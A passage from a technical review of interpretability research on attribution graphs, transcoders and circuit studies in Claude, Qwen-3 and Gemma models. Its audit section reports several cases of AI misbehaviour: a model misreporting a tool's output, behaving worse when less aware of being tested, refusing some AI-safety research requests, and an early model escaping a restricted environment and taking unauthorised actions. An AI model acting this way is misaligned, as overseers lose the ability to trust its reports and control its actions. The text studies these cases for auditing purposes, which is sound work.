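To test the account, the researchers deleted the character-count subspace in one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same size. They also replaced the average vector for the true count in the aluminum prompt with the average vector for other counts. This changed whether Haiku predicted a line break, even when they changed only the six dimensions. A similar replacement worked for the number of characters left.

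They also used the mechanism to design inputs that would mislead the model. On other text, some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in a git diff (a list of code changes). There, a model may need to count from the marker instead of the previous line break. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and Haiku no longer reliably predicted the line break.

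The researchers inserted 180 two-character sequences at the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. A few, mostly ones that looked like code or delimiters, disrupted the prediction badly. Sequences that drew more of the heads' attention tended to lower the probability of a break more. This is stronger evidence than the result of deleting a subspace, because the researchers used what they knew about particular heads to predict a failure on ordinary input.

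To test whether features were needed, Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to find the mechanism by probing and patching. They made little progress; they did not know that Haiku keeps line width separate from character count, or that it represents width only at line breaks. They learned both facts from the attribution graph.

The features alone were not enough either. The researchers saw dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but could not tell them apart by reading examples of text that activated them. The roles became clear only after the researchers ran tests on the rewrapped prose and plotted each feature against the count. Even then, a feature graph represents the work of a boundary head as many separate interactions between pairs of features, while the geometric account represents it as one rotation. The researchers call this extra complication a complexity tax.

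The geometric account took the researchers a lot of time, and it worked because character count is a known quantity that they could vary at will. They relied on features alone for the steps that choose the next word. They did not work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles words that span several tokens. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-wrapping tests on open models and found that automatically written feature labels often miss a feature's role in counting. It also reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

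### Circuits in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Anthropic used attribution graphs, following the methods of Kamath and colleagues, to study transcripts that its auditors found puzzling. It also used a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model, and activation oracles, which are copies of Claude fine-tuned to describe an activation's meaning in words.

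| Question in the audit | Circuit traced? | Other tools | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model misreport a tool's output? | Yes | Features, activation oracle | It used an answer it had computed earlier |
| Why did it switch back and forth between two answers in training? | Yes | Features, activation oracle | It had memorised a wrong answer |
| Why did early versions reply in a different language from the user's? | No | Features, activation oracle | The model inferred the user's native language long before replying |
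| Why did it refuse some requests for help with AI safety research? | No | Features, activation oracle | Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active before the reply began |
| Does it behave worse when it is less aware of being tested? | No | Steering, activation oracle | Somewhat, in some tests |
| What changed during the later stages of training? | No | Features compared between versions | Nothing particularly concerning |

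Auditors gave Opus 4.6 a tool that returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was misleading the user on purpose.

The attribution graph showed two paths competing to determine the number the model reported. On one path, the model attended to the tool's result, where an "ends in 92" feature was active. On the other, which won, it attended to the user's question, where an "ends in 91" feature was active because the model had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. Anthropic concluded that the wrong report came from this earlier computation and not from an intention to deceive.

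However, deception features became active after the model had written 491, and an activation oracle described the reply at that point as deceptive. When researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as whether the output was really 491. Anthropic interprets this as the model recognising afterwards that its report was misleading.

The graph shows where the number came from, but not why the model presented its own answer as the tool's or why it did not correct itself once the deception features were active. Anthropic also does not report weakening either path to see whether the answer changed, a test that Lindsey and colleagues ran on their Haiku graphs.

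The other graph concerns what Anthropic calls answer thrashing. During training, Opus 4.6 worked on a geometry problem whose answer is 24. It repeatedly calculated 24 but kept writing 48, which it described as an accident. The training data mislabeled the answer as 48, so the model had received higher rewards for giving that answer. Anthropic traced the "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. An activation oracle applied to the same part of the text also gave 48 as the standard answer.

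In both cases, the model settled on a number while reading the question, and that number later competed with other evidence. Anthropic did not see answer thrashing in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to be common outside training.

The activation oracles are easier to use than graphs but provide a different kind of evidence. Anthropic demonstrates them on the carrot couplet from the Haiku study. Given the activation at the new-line token, the oracle wrote that the next line would probably involve a rabbit. This agrees with the "rabbit" features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku, but it does not show that Opus 4.6 had planned the word. The oracle is a language model, so it could have supplied "rabbit" from an activation that represented only a nursery rhyme about a carrot. The oracle also does not test whether Opus 4.6 uses the information.

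### Features and steering in other Claude audits

Much of Anthropic's audit work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking, its behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. To study this in Opus 4.6, researchers recorded activations on pairs of prompts, such as one telling the model it was being tested and one telling it that it was having a conversation. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then weakened that direction while the model ran.

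Weakening the direction that distinguishes testing from conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour in simulated audits, mainly cooperation with harmful requests and instructions. The rate rose above that of the unmodified Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other evaluation-awareness directions and random directions had much smaller effects. Harmful behaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

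Anthropic gives two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest, or asking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do so outside tests as well. Steering cannot distinguish between these explanations because it changes a direction without showing which later computations use it. Tracing a circuit from the direction to the decision to refuse could help, but Anthropic did not do this. The intervention was also incomplete, since the activation oracle still found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in a fairly large share of the blackmail transcripts.

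Comparing features between versions of a model gave a clearer warning in the earlier audit of Sonnet 4.5 than in the audit of Opus 4.6. Features for evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 became much more active on alignment tests during training, while the changes found in Opus 4.6 were mostly intended, such as stronger features for uncertainty in tests of honesty.

The published accounts of the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, also centre on features. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of notes on the model's system card, Anthropic again trained one sparse autoencoder about two thirds of the way through the model, then used gradients to estimate which features most influenced an output. These estimates are causal, but they rank features individually and do not show how features affect one another, so they do not amount to a circuit.

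*Section 4b* of the same notes describes how Anthropic used the features to monitor training. Software sampled transcripts, flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception or reward hacking were unusually active, and grouped and filtered them for concerning behaviour. This helps auditors find episodes worth reading and covers far more text than researchers could study with graphs, but finding the cause of each episode takes further work.

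The features did help auditors interpret what early versions of Mythos Preview had done. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that those versions sometimes took reckless or unauthorised actions in pursuit of a user's goal. In one case, the model escaped from a restricted environment and publicised how it did so. Anthropic's tools detected active features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. An active concealment feature is evidence that the model represented concealment, but the tool case in Opus 4.6 shows why auditors should not treat such features as proof of motive.

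Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.7. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that suppressing representations of evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said the result needed further work and released the model without fully resolving it.

### Representations that Claude can put into words

Sparse autoencoder features do not reveal whether the model could report the concepts behind them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic instead look for representations that a model could put into words, whether or not it does so.

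Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives showing how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's causal effect on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. Unlike the logit contributions that Lieberum and colleagues calculated for Chinchilla, this measure includes effects that pass through later parts of the model.

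The researchers call the set of representations they find the J-space. It lies in a band of intermediate layers, according to *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists who discussed the work with one of its authors while it was in progress. The paper reports that a model can describe the contents of the J-space, hold them in mind on request, and use them for intermediate reasoning steps that it does not write out. The "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin would be an example. The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace in theories of the human brain, where a small part of mental activity becomes available for report and deliberate thought. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and stresses that the result does not settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

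The lens finds representations but does not trace the circuit of heads and MLPs that produced them on a particular prompt. It could help auditors in cases like the hidden-goal variant of Haiku by listing concepts that the model represents but has not mentioned. Because the lens averages over many contexts, it describes an activation's usual effect, and the effect on an unusual prompt could be different.

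## Feature circuits in open-weight models

Outside researchers cannot rerun Anthropic's experiments on Claude, but anyone can trace feature circuits in an open-weight model for which someone has trained transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen did this for five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to find out whether models plan words in advance and whether larger models do it more. They started from the couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku ended with "rabbit" in a study that Ameisen co-wrote.

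### A two-part definition of planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes the model both to write that word at least two tokens later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. The representation is used only for planning ahead, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

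The definition is stricter than the standard in several earlier studies, which trained a classifier to predict a model's later output from its activations. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one such test, in which the classifier predicts which animal a model will introduce in the next sentence of a story. The classifier did fairly well on Llama-3 8B, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 at most layers. They then replaced all the activations at the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time, so the information the classifier used mostly did not determine the model's choice.

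### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The main test uses descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "an accountant", so the model has to choose the article before it writes the noun. The dataset has 458 descriptions, of which 353 require "a" and 105 require "an".

All five models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time. Only the 14B model did as well on "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models fell in between.

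A second task shows that the smaller models can produce the right answer without choosing the preceding verb to fit it. Given a sentence in which there were 5 dogs and 4 left, the model should continue with "is 1", but models below 8B parameters mostly chose "are". When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

In the 14B model's graph for the accountant sentence, "accountant" features are active at "is", before the model has written the article. They activate features that promote "an". To test this across the dataset, the researchers counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last token and either promoted the planned word or had that word in five of its ten strongest text examples. They then ran three experiments:

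- They took examples that a model had answered correctly and set its planning features to zero. This made the correct article less likely when it was "an" and had almost no effect when it was "a".
- They took examples that a model had answered wrongly and multiplied its planning features by five. This made "an" much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models, and again hardly affected "a". Multiplying the same number of random features did not help.
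- They repeated both changes while freezing all the other features, so that the planning features could act on the output only directly. Setting them to zero now did less harm, and multiplying them made the answer worse as often as better.

The third experiment tests a simpler explanation, that an "accountant" feature raises the logit of "an" directly, with no intermediate step. The direct effects are weak, which suggests that the planning features work largely through the "say an" features. The asymmetry between the articles also makes sense if "a" is the default, because the model would then need the noun only to choose "an".

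Hanna and Ameisen find the same kind of mechanism in "there is 1 dog left", which is hard to see as one word. This is their reply to the objection that "an accountant" is effectively a single long word, so that writing "an" is just starting the word. Even so, the planned word comes directly after the word that prepares for it, the shortest distance their definition allows.

The mechanism was weaker in other languages. With the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the models had few planning features, and changing them had little effect. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, as in "two loaves of bread". The researchers swapped planning features between sentences in a set of ten such sentences. The measure word changed to match in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and up to 52% in larger ones, but direct effects accounted for only around half of this effect.

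The 4B and 8B models seem to fail on "an" because the planning features are often missing. Far fewer of these features were active when the models got the article wrong than when they got it right. The 14B model had many active in both cases, so its remaining errors must have another cause.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

To study longer-range planning, the researchers had Qwen-3 32B write 985 opening lines on 43 topics and had each of the smaller models complete them. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% counting rhymes that match only the vowel, such as "craze" and "page".

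The researchers built graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In the larger models, the second line usually starts with little sign of planning. Partway through, features for being near the end of a line of poetry become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy features for its sound, such as "rhymes with -ayed", into the second line. The copied features eventually promote a rhyming word.

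Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so the researchers had to test the role of the near-end features separately. Multiplying these features by five early in the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too early. Multiplying them by −5 reduced the rhyming rate to below 20% in the same models, on couplets they had previously rhymed.

Researchers tested for planning by suppressing the sound features at the end of the first line and adding those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of planning. The words before the rhyme also changed more than random sampling would explain.

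However, the new words did not make the model more likely to produce the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one and had the model finish each with the intervention still on, it produced the new rhyme equally often from both. If the model had built the altered line around the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often from the altered line.

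Some results hinted at planning over a few words. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active in the 14B model before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers amplified such features while the models continued unrelated children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to suit the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even with the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had adapted the words before it.

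### Why the couplet results disagree

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion without transcoders. They tested 23 open models from the Qwen-3, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and reported both kinds of planning in all of them. They note that the Haiku evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model.

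For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected 105 opening lines and averaged the model's activations at the end of the line. Subtracting one average from another gave a vector for changing one rhyme into the other. They added this vector at a single token and let the model write the second line. For example, after an opening line about a house of "sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B would normally write that the house stood for years, "enduring every trick". With the vector for "-ain", it favoured "sun and rain".

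To test whether the earlier words of the second line set up its rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the models supply a new last word. For example, someone who reads "enduring sun and" is likely to add "rain" without knowing that a rhyme is needed. The models supplied a word with the right rhyme sound more often than chance, and about as often for altered lines as for normal ones.

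| | Lindsey and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | 23 open models, 1B to 32B, including Qwen-3 |
| What they changed | Features for a planned word | Features for a rhyme sound | Average difference between two rhyme sounds |
| Evidence about the words before the rhyme | Graphs and individual rewritten lines | Whether the altered line makes the new rhyme more likely, with the intervention still on | Whether the line alone leads to the rhyme sound |
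| Result | Planned word shapes the line | Little backward planning | Backward planning in every model, weaker in small ones |

Model size may explain part of the difference between Haiku and Qwen-3, since planning increased with size in both studies of open models, but Haiku's size is unpublished. Size cannot explain why two groups reached different conclusions about models from the same Qwen-3 family. Differences between their tests are a more likely reason. Hanna and Ameisen amplified the new sound features sevenfold and kept them amplified while comparing the two lines, which could force the model to rhyme and hide a small contribution from the wording. Their rule for finding sound features also missed many of them, so some of the original rhyme probably remained. Maar and colleagues required only a result above chance, which makes their test more sensitive to weak preparation.

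Their vector may also encode more than sound, because words such as "rain" and "pain" share associations as well as a rhyme. A vector averaged over lines that end in such words could push the second line towards a topic that makes them likely. Their question-answering experiment has a similar problem. Changing the planned answer from "elephant" to "whale" made models, even small ones, write "a" instead of "an". But all the "elephant" questions call for "an", so the vector could contain the article itself. The Qwen-3 study froze the later features to rule this out, but they did not.

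The token where the rhyme is stored also bears on whether a model is planning. In Haiku, the planned word is represented at the new-line token, which has no sound, so the model must have put it there. Maar and colleagues found that intervening at that token changed the rhyme effectively only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In the other models, including Qwen-3, the intervention worked at the last word of the first line. That word has a sound whether or not the model is planning, so a model could look up the sound later when it needs a rhyme.

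The circuit that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B resembles the Qwen-3 one. Two attention heads read the rhyme from the end of the first line. They attend there throughout the second line but usually affect the output only near its end. In four examples, copying only these two heads' outputs from a run with the intervention reproduced 59–93% of its effect. Both circuits therefore mainly shape the last few words of the line. Even in Haiku's line, "like" comes only three words before "rabbit", although Haiku also restructured whole lines to reach a new ending.

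The transcoders could also explain some of the difference between the Haiku and Qwen-3 results. Haiku's cross-layer transcoder has features for whole planned words, while the Qwen-3 transcoders, which treat each layer separately, mostly yielded features for vowels and final consonants. Qwen-3 could represent a planned word that its transcoders have no feature for. The prompts also differ. Few words rhyme with "grab it", so a writer who does not plan ahead may get stuck, but "stayed" has dozens of easy rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half the poems they examined, so a random sample of Haiku's couplets might look more like the Qwen-3 results than the carrot example does.

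Training is the hardest factor to assess. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in models tuned to follow instructions than in their base versions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning more than ordinary pretraining does. In pretraining, the model always continues from the correct earlier words, so a bad choice of article does little harm to its later predictions, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistakes. Neither study tests this, and nobody has published the couplet experiments on versions of Haiku from before and after its later training.

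### Transcoders for larger models

Hanna and Ameisen, whose transcoders covered models only up to 14 billion parameters, name the lack of open transcoders as the main obstacle to larger studies. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its open Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoders for every layer of all five models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The wider set of transcoders has about 256,000 features per layer, or some 16 million across the 62 layers of the 27B model.

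The release's transcoders are mostly per-layer. It includes cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used for Haiku, only for the 270M and 1B models. Because each feature of a cross-layer transcoder writes to its own layer and every later one, a version for the 27B model would need 1,953 sets of decoder vectors instead of 62. On a test prompt with the 1B model, McDougall and colleagues found that the cross-layer version needed fewer features to account for the same share of influence. A graph of the 27B model made with per-layer transcoders will therefore probably be more cluttered than one made with a cross-layer transcoder.

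Some of the 27B transcoders also have a skip connection, a matrix that maps an MLP's input directly to its output. It handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, which improves accuracy and leaves the rest to the features. Because the skip connection is linear, researchers can still calculate edges through it.

Most work still uses smaller models, even though tools for larger ones are available. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) studied circuits for storing and retrieving information in Qwen-3, then repeated the analysis with the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for the 1B and 4B models only. The features for reading and writing memory had little causal effect at 1B and a clear one at 4B, but the paper did not test them at 27B. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026) uses Gemma 2 2B for all its experiments. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses its own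 transcoders, trained for a Gemma 3 4B model that also processes images.

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared a 7B maths model with a version trained to reason at length. They trained features to capture only the difference between the two models' MLPs, which avoided having to explain a whole model. On average, 0.1 to 10 features were active per token in each layer, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. Using attribution graphs, they traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features more than halved answer length without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The approach could suit larger models, but it cannot explain anything the original model already did.

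### A feature circuit in Gemma 3 27B

At least one published circuit, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026), uses the 27B transcoders. That paper appeared a month before the Qwen-3 paper, so the Qwen-3 work can be described as the largest feature-circuit study on open models by its range of models and tasks, but not by model size.

The study tests whether Gemma 3 27B can detect interference with its own activations. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream at layer 37 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Across 500 concepts, the model answered yes in about 39% of trials with an added vector and in none without one.

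In the proposed circuit, "gate" features in later layers promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing unusual has happened. "Evidence carrier" features, most of them soon after layer 37, become more active as the injection gets stronger. They suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

There is fairly strong evidence that the gates account for much of the model's decision to report an injection, though other parts must contribute. When the researchers reset the top 200 gate candidates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed values into runs without an injection, the model falsely reported one in up to 25.1% of trials.

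The evidence carriers are harder to describe because there are hundreds of thousands of them, and different concepts activate different ones. Removing all of them roughly doubled the activation of the strongest gate for the six concepts tested, which supports the proposed link. Removing only the highest-ranked carriers barely changed how often the model detected the injection. This half of the circuit is closer to a statistical pattern than to a list of parts, and the attribution graphs show only its most prominent members. Unlike the Haiku graphs, which explain how the model handles an ordinary prompt, these graphs explain its response to a vector that the researchers inserted.

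*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) criticizes the account for relying on separately trained features and on components chosen by a cut-off in their attribution scores. It instead proposes a small circuit of attention heads and reports finding it in three model families. The Gemma study, however, found that disabling entire attention layers barely affected detection and that no single head it examined helped predict which injections the model would notice. A single head's effect can be hard to detect if other heads compensate, as in GPT-2 small, but that would not explain why disabling a whole layer did so little.

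## Checks of attribution graphs against the underlying model

Critics of the Gemma introspection circuit objected that it relied on features trained separately from the model, and the same objection applies to every attribution graph. A transcoder learns to copy the outputs of a model's MLPs, and it could do this well while computing them differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked how much of the model's activity the features reproduce, how much of each graph consists of unexplained error, and whether the model responds to interventions as the graphs predict. They developed most of these checks on their 18-layer research model, 18L, so there is less evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

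### How closely the transcoders copy the MLPs

The most basic check is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the CLT's estimates are from the true MLP outputs, relative to the size of those outputs. The table gives this error for the largest CLT trained on each model.

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
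| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |

Haiku's CLT has three times as many features as the other model's and uses more than twice as many on each token, yet its error is almost twice as large. In both models, larger CLTs had lower error and scored better on automated measures of feature interpretability. These figures are averages over many text samples, and the error on a particular prompt can be much higher.

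A stricter check measures how often the full replacement model, which runs without error correction, picks the same next token as the original model. With 18L's largest CLT, the two agreed on 50% of prompts. The researchers drew these prompts at random from ordinary text and kept only those where 18L was right and less than 80% confident. This filter removed the easy tokens, so agreement on unfiltered text would probably be higher. Haiku's CLT may not do as well because its error is larger.

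Ameisen and colleagues call this a hard test because one bad estimate can spoil everything after it. Attribution graphs add the errors back, so they should be judged by how much those errors contribute to the result.

### Completeness and replacement scores

The researchers measure this with two scores between 0 and 1. The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. If *I*_t is the influence of node *t* on the output, and *e*_t is the share of its input that comes from error nodes, then

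completeness = Σ_t *I*_t (1 − *e*_t) / Σ_t *I*_t

The output counts as a node with an influence of 1. Every path traced back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node, and the replacement score is the share of influence from paths that end at tokens.

In the earlier example with invented weights, "Austin" got 0.8 of its input from "Texas" and 0.2 directly from "Dallas". Suppose an error node supplies half the input to "Texas". The replacement score is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The completeness score is higher, (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.78, because it counts all the input to "Austin" as explained, even though "Texas" is only half explained.

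The gap between the completeness and replacement scores widens as paths get longer. If features account for 80% of the input at every step, they account for 0.8² = 64% of a two-step path and 0.8⁴ = 41% of a four-step path. This helps explain why, on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone", graphs from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter paths. On the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

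The researchers calculated both scores on 260 random prompts. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most. Adding more features also improved them, but by less each time.

The completeness scores of the acronym prompt's pruned graphs, given earlier, show what each further cut costs.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness | Completeness lost per 10 nodes removed |
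|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 236 to 137 | 0.87 to 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 90% to 80% | 137 to 55 | 0.83 to 0.70 | 0.016 |
| 80% to 70% | 55 to 27 | 0.70 to 0.58 | 0.043 |

The first hundred or so nodes removed contribute very little. Below the default threshold of 80%, each node removed has nearly three times the effect of one removed in the step before, so stopping at 80% is somewhat justified.

Both scores count a feature as explained even if its label is wrong or nobody can say what it represents, so neither measures understanding. Ameisen and colleagues write that their labels are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. They also did not score the simplified supernode diagrams, such as the one that runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". These diagrams deliberately leave out parts that the model needs but that seem uninteresting, like features that only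 indicate that an addition prompt is about maths.

### Predicting the effect of removing a feature

Removing a feature with a lot of influence in the graph should also change the model's output more than removing one with little influence. On 20 prompts, the researchers removed every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the strength of the feature's activation. The graph's multi-step paths therefore contain real information about the model.

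They then tested whether the graph predicts the effect of one feature on another. They removed each feature, measured how much the activation of every later feature changed, and compared this with the influence that the graph assigned to the pair. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the graph ranks the effects in exactly the right order and 0 means its ranking is unrelated to the measured one. Few pairs had a large predicted influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

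The test checks the order of the effects but not their size. It also ignores their direction, because the researchers took absolute values on both sides. A graph that shows one feature promoting another would therefore score just as well if the first actually suppressed the second. Some of the agreement may also be automatic because of how the interventions work.

Some predictions may fail because of self-correction, in which components that were inactive on the original prompt respond to the removal and dampen its effect. Similar compensation may have distorted the patching results in Chinchilla.

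### Disturbing both models in the same way

Removing features that are already in the graph tests specific predictions. To test the local replacement model as a whole, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to it and to 18L, kept the attention patterns frozen in both, and compared how the change spread through later layers. They made the change at a single token in one of three ways:

- altering the activation of a feature in an earlier layer
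- adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream
- adding a random direction to the residual stream

They consider the first closest to normal use, because random directions may fall where the model is barely active, and the replacement model is most sensitive to changes along encoder vectors.

One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with a predicted response that has the same length as the true one but points about 37° away from it. If the error is relative to the true response's squared length, the error for such a prediction is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

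The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction of the response drifts gradually, but its size can become extremely inaccurate. The researchers suspect that the frozen rescaling factors cause this. In the real model, a change that lengthens the residual stream also increases the factor the model divides it by, which limits the effect. The local replacement model keeps that factor fixed.

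The largest CLTs for 18L had lower reconstruction errors than smaller ones, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the response and clearly worse at predicting its size. Per-layer transcoders predicted the direction about as well as CLTs. Their error was smaller one layer after the change but grew slightly faster after that. Adding features thus improves the scores that are easiest to report without making the mechanism more faithful, which is a reason for caution about Haiku, whose CLT is larger still.

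The researchers acknowledge that these results seem to conflict with the many successful interventions in the case studies. Part of the explanation is that those interventions are coarse, since they usually change several features at once and check only whether other features and the output move in the expected direction. The researchers also try several intervention layers and use the one with the largest effect. A graph's predictions are far more detailed. In principle, it should predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature. The measurements on 18L suggest that these predictions are fairly accurate over a few layers and much less accurate over many.

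### Interventions that confirm the graph automatically

An intervention can agree with the graph even if the graph misdescribes the model, as with inhibiting "Dallas" to weaken "Texas". One of the 18L examples shows why. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Analytics" activate a "say _A" feature, which promotes an A in the second position. That feature activates "say DA_" features, which activate "say DAG" features.

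Suppose a researcher inhibits the "Analytics" features and sees "say _A" weaken. Constrained patching fixes every MLP output up to the intervention layer and freezes the attention patterns. If "say _A" reads from the residual stream at that layer, only the contribution of the "Analytics" decoder vectors has changed in its input. The graph's edge measures that same contribution, so the drop has to match it. If the edge is 2, reversing the sign of the "Analytics" features must lower the pre-activation of "say _A" by 4, whatever the real MLPs would have done.

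If "say DA_" lies after the intervention layer and also weakens, the change has propagated through the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. Other mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or a multi-step effect may not exist in the real model.

Researchers also choose how strongly to intervene. Reversing the sign of "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output, but setting it to −5 times its original activation had a visible effect. Ameisen and colleagues give a reasonable explanation: "say _A" contains a single feature and works indirectly, while the group for the first letter contains six. But if researchers can always follow a weak result with a stronger intervention, it is hard for an experiment to count against the graph. Choosing the strength and layer in advance would make the test stricter.

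### The prompts on which the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. This is a judgement rather than a measured success rate, and they say it is difficult to quantify precisely. The estimate does not apply to text in general, because they chose the prompts. Even in the successful cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

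Several kinds of prompt cause trouble:

- **Prompts where the key step is deciding where to look.** Frozen attention patterns hide how Haiku picks the name after "Aunt" or the correct option in a multiple-choice question.
- **Unusual text.** In one test, a user asked Haiku in scrambled letters and capitals for an office macro that steals passwords, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The CLT had probably seen little text like it.
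- **Answers that depend on something not happening.** The graph omits inactive features, such as the "can't answer" features when Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport.
- **Long or complicated prompts.** Graphs grow with the length of the prompt, and a pruned graph can still be too large for a person to make sense of.

The second is the most awkward for safety work, because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use strange text. The third has no general solution. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that would become active if one other feature were removed, but they expect to keep relying on pairs of contrasting prompts.

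The published cases come from the quarter of attempts that succeeded, so they cannot show how often Haiku uses a mechanism. They also lean towards mechanisms that the method can detect, so the fact that most of them depend on MLP features is weak evidence of how much Haiku's reasoning depends on attention. Lindsey and colleagues argue that such a method is best judged like a microscope, by the discoveries it makes possible. That is a fair defence of individual findings where changing the features changed the output as expected, but it doesn't help an auditor who needs to know whether the graph for a new prompt has missed something important.

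### A replication on a known circuit

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested attribution graphs on a behaviour of GPT-2 small that was already understood. It used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with two digits greater than 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had earlier traced this behaviour to particular MLP neurons, which raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

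Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with about 590,000 features, of which 79 were active per token. The replacement model's next token matched the original model's 59% of the time, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's results. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten likeliest answers. They then varied the starting year and recorded which answers each feature promoted.

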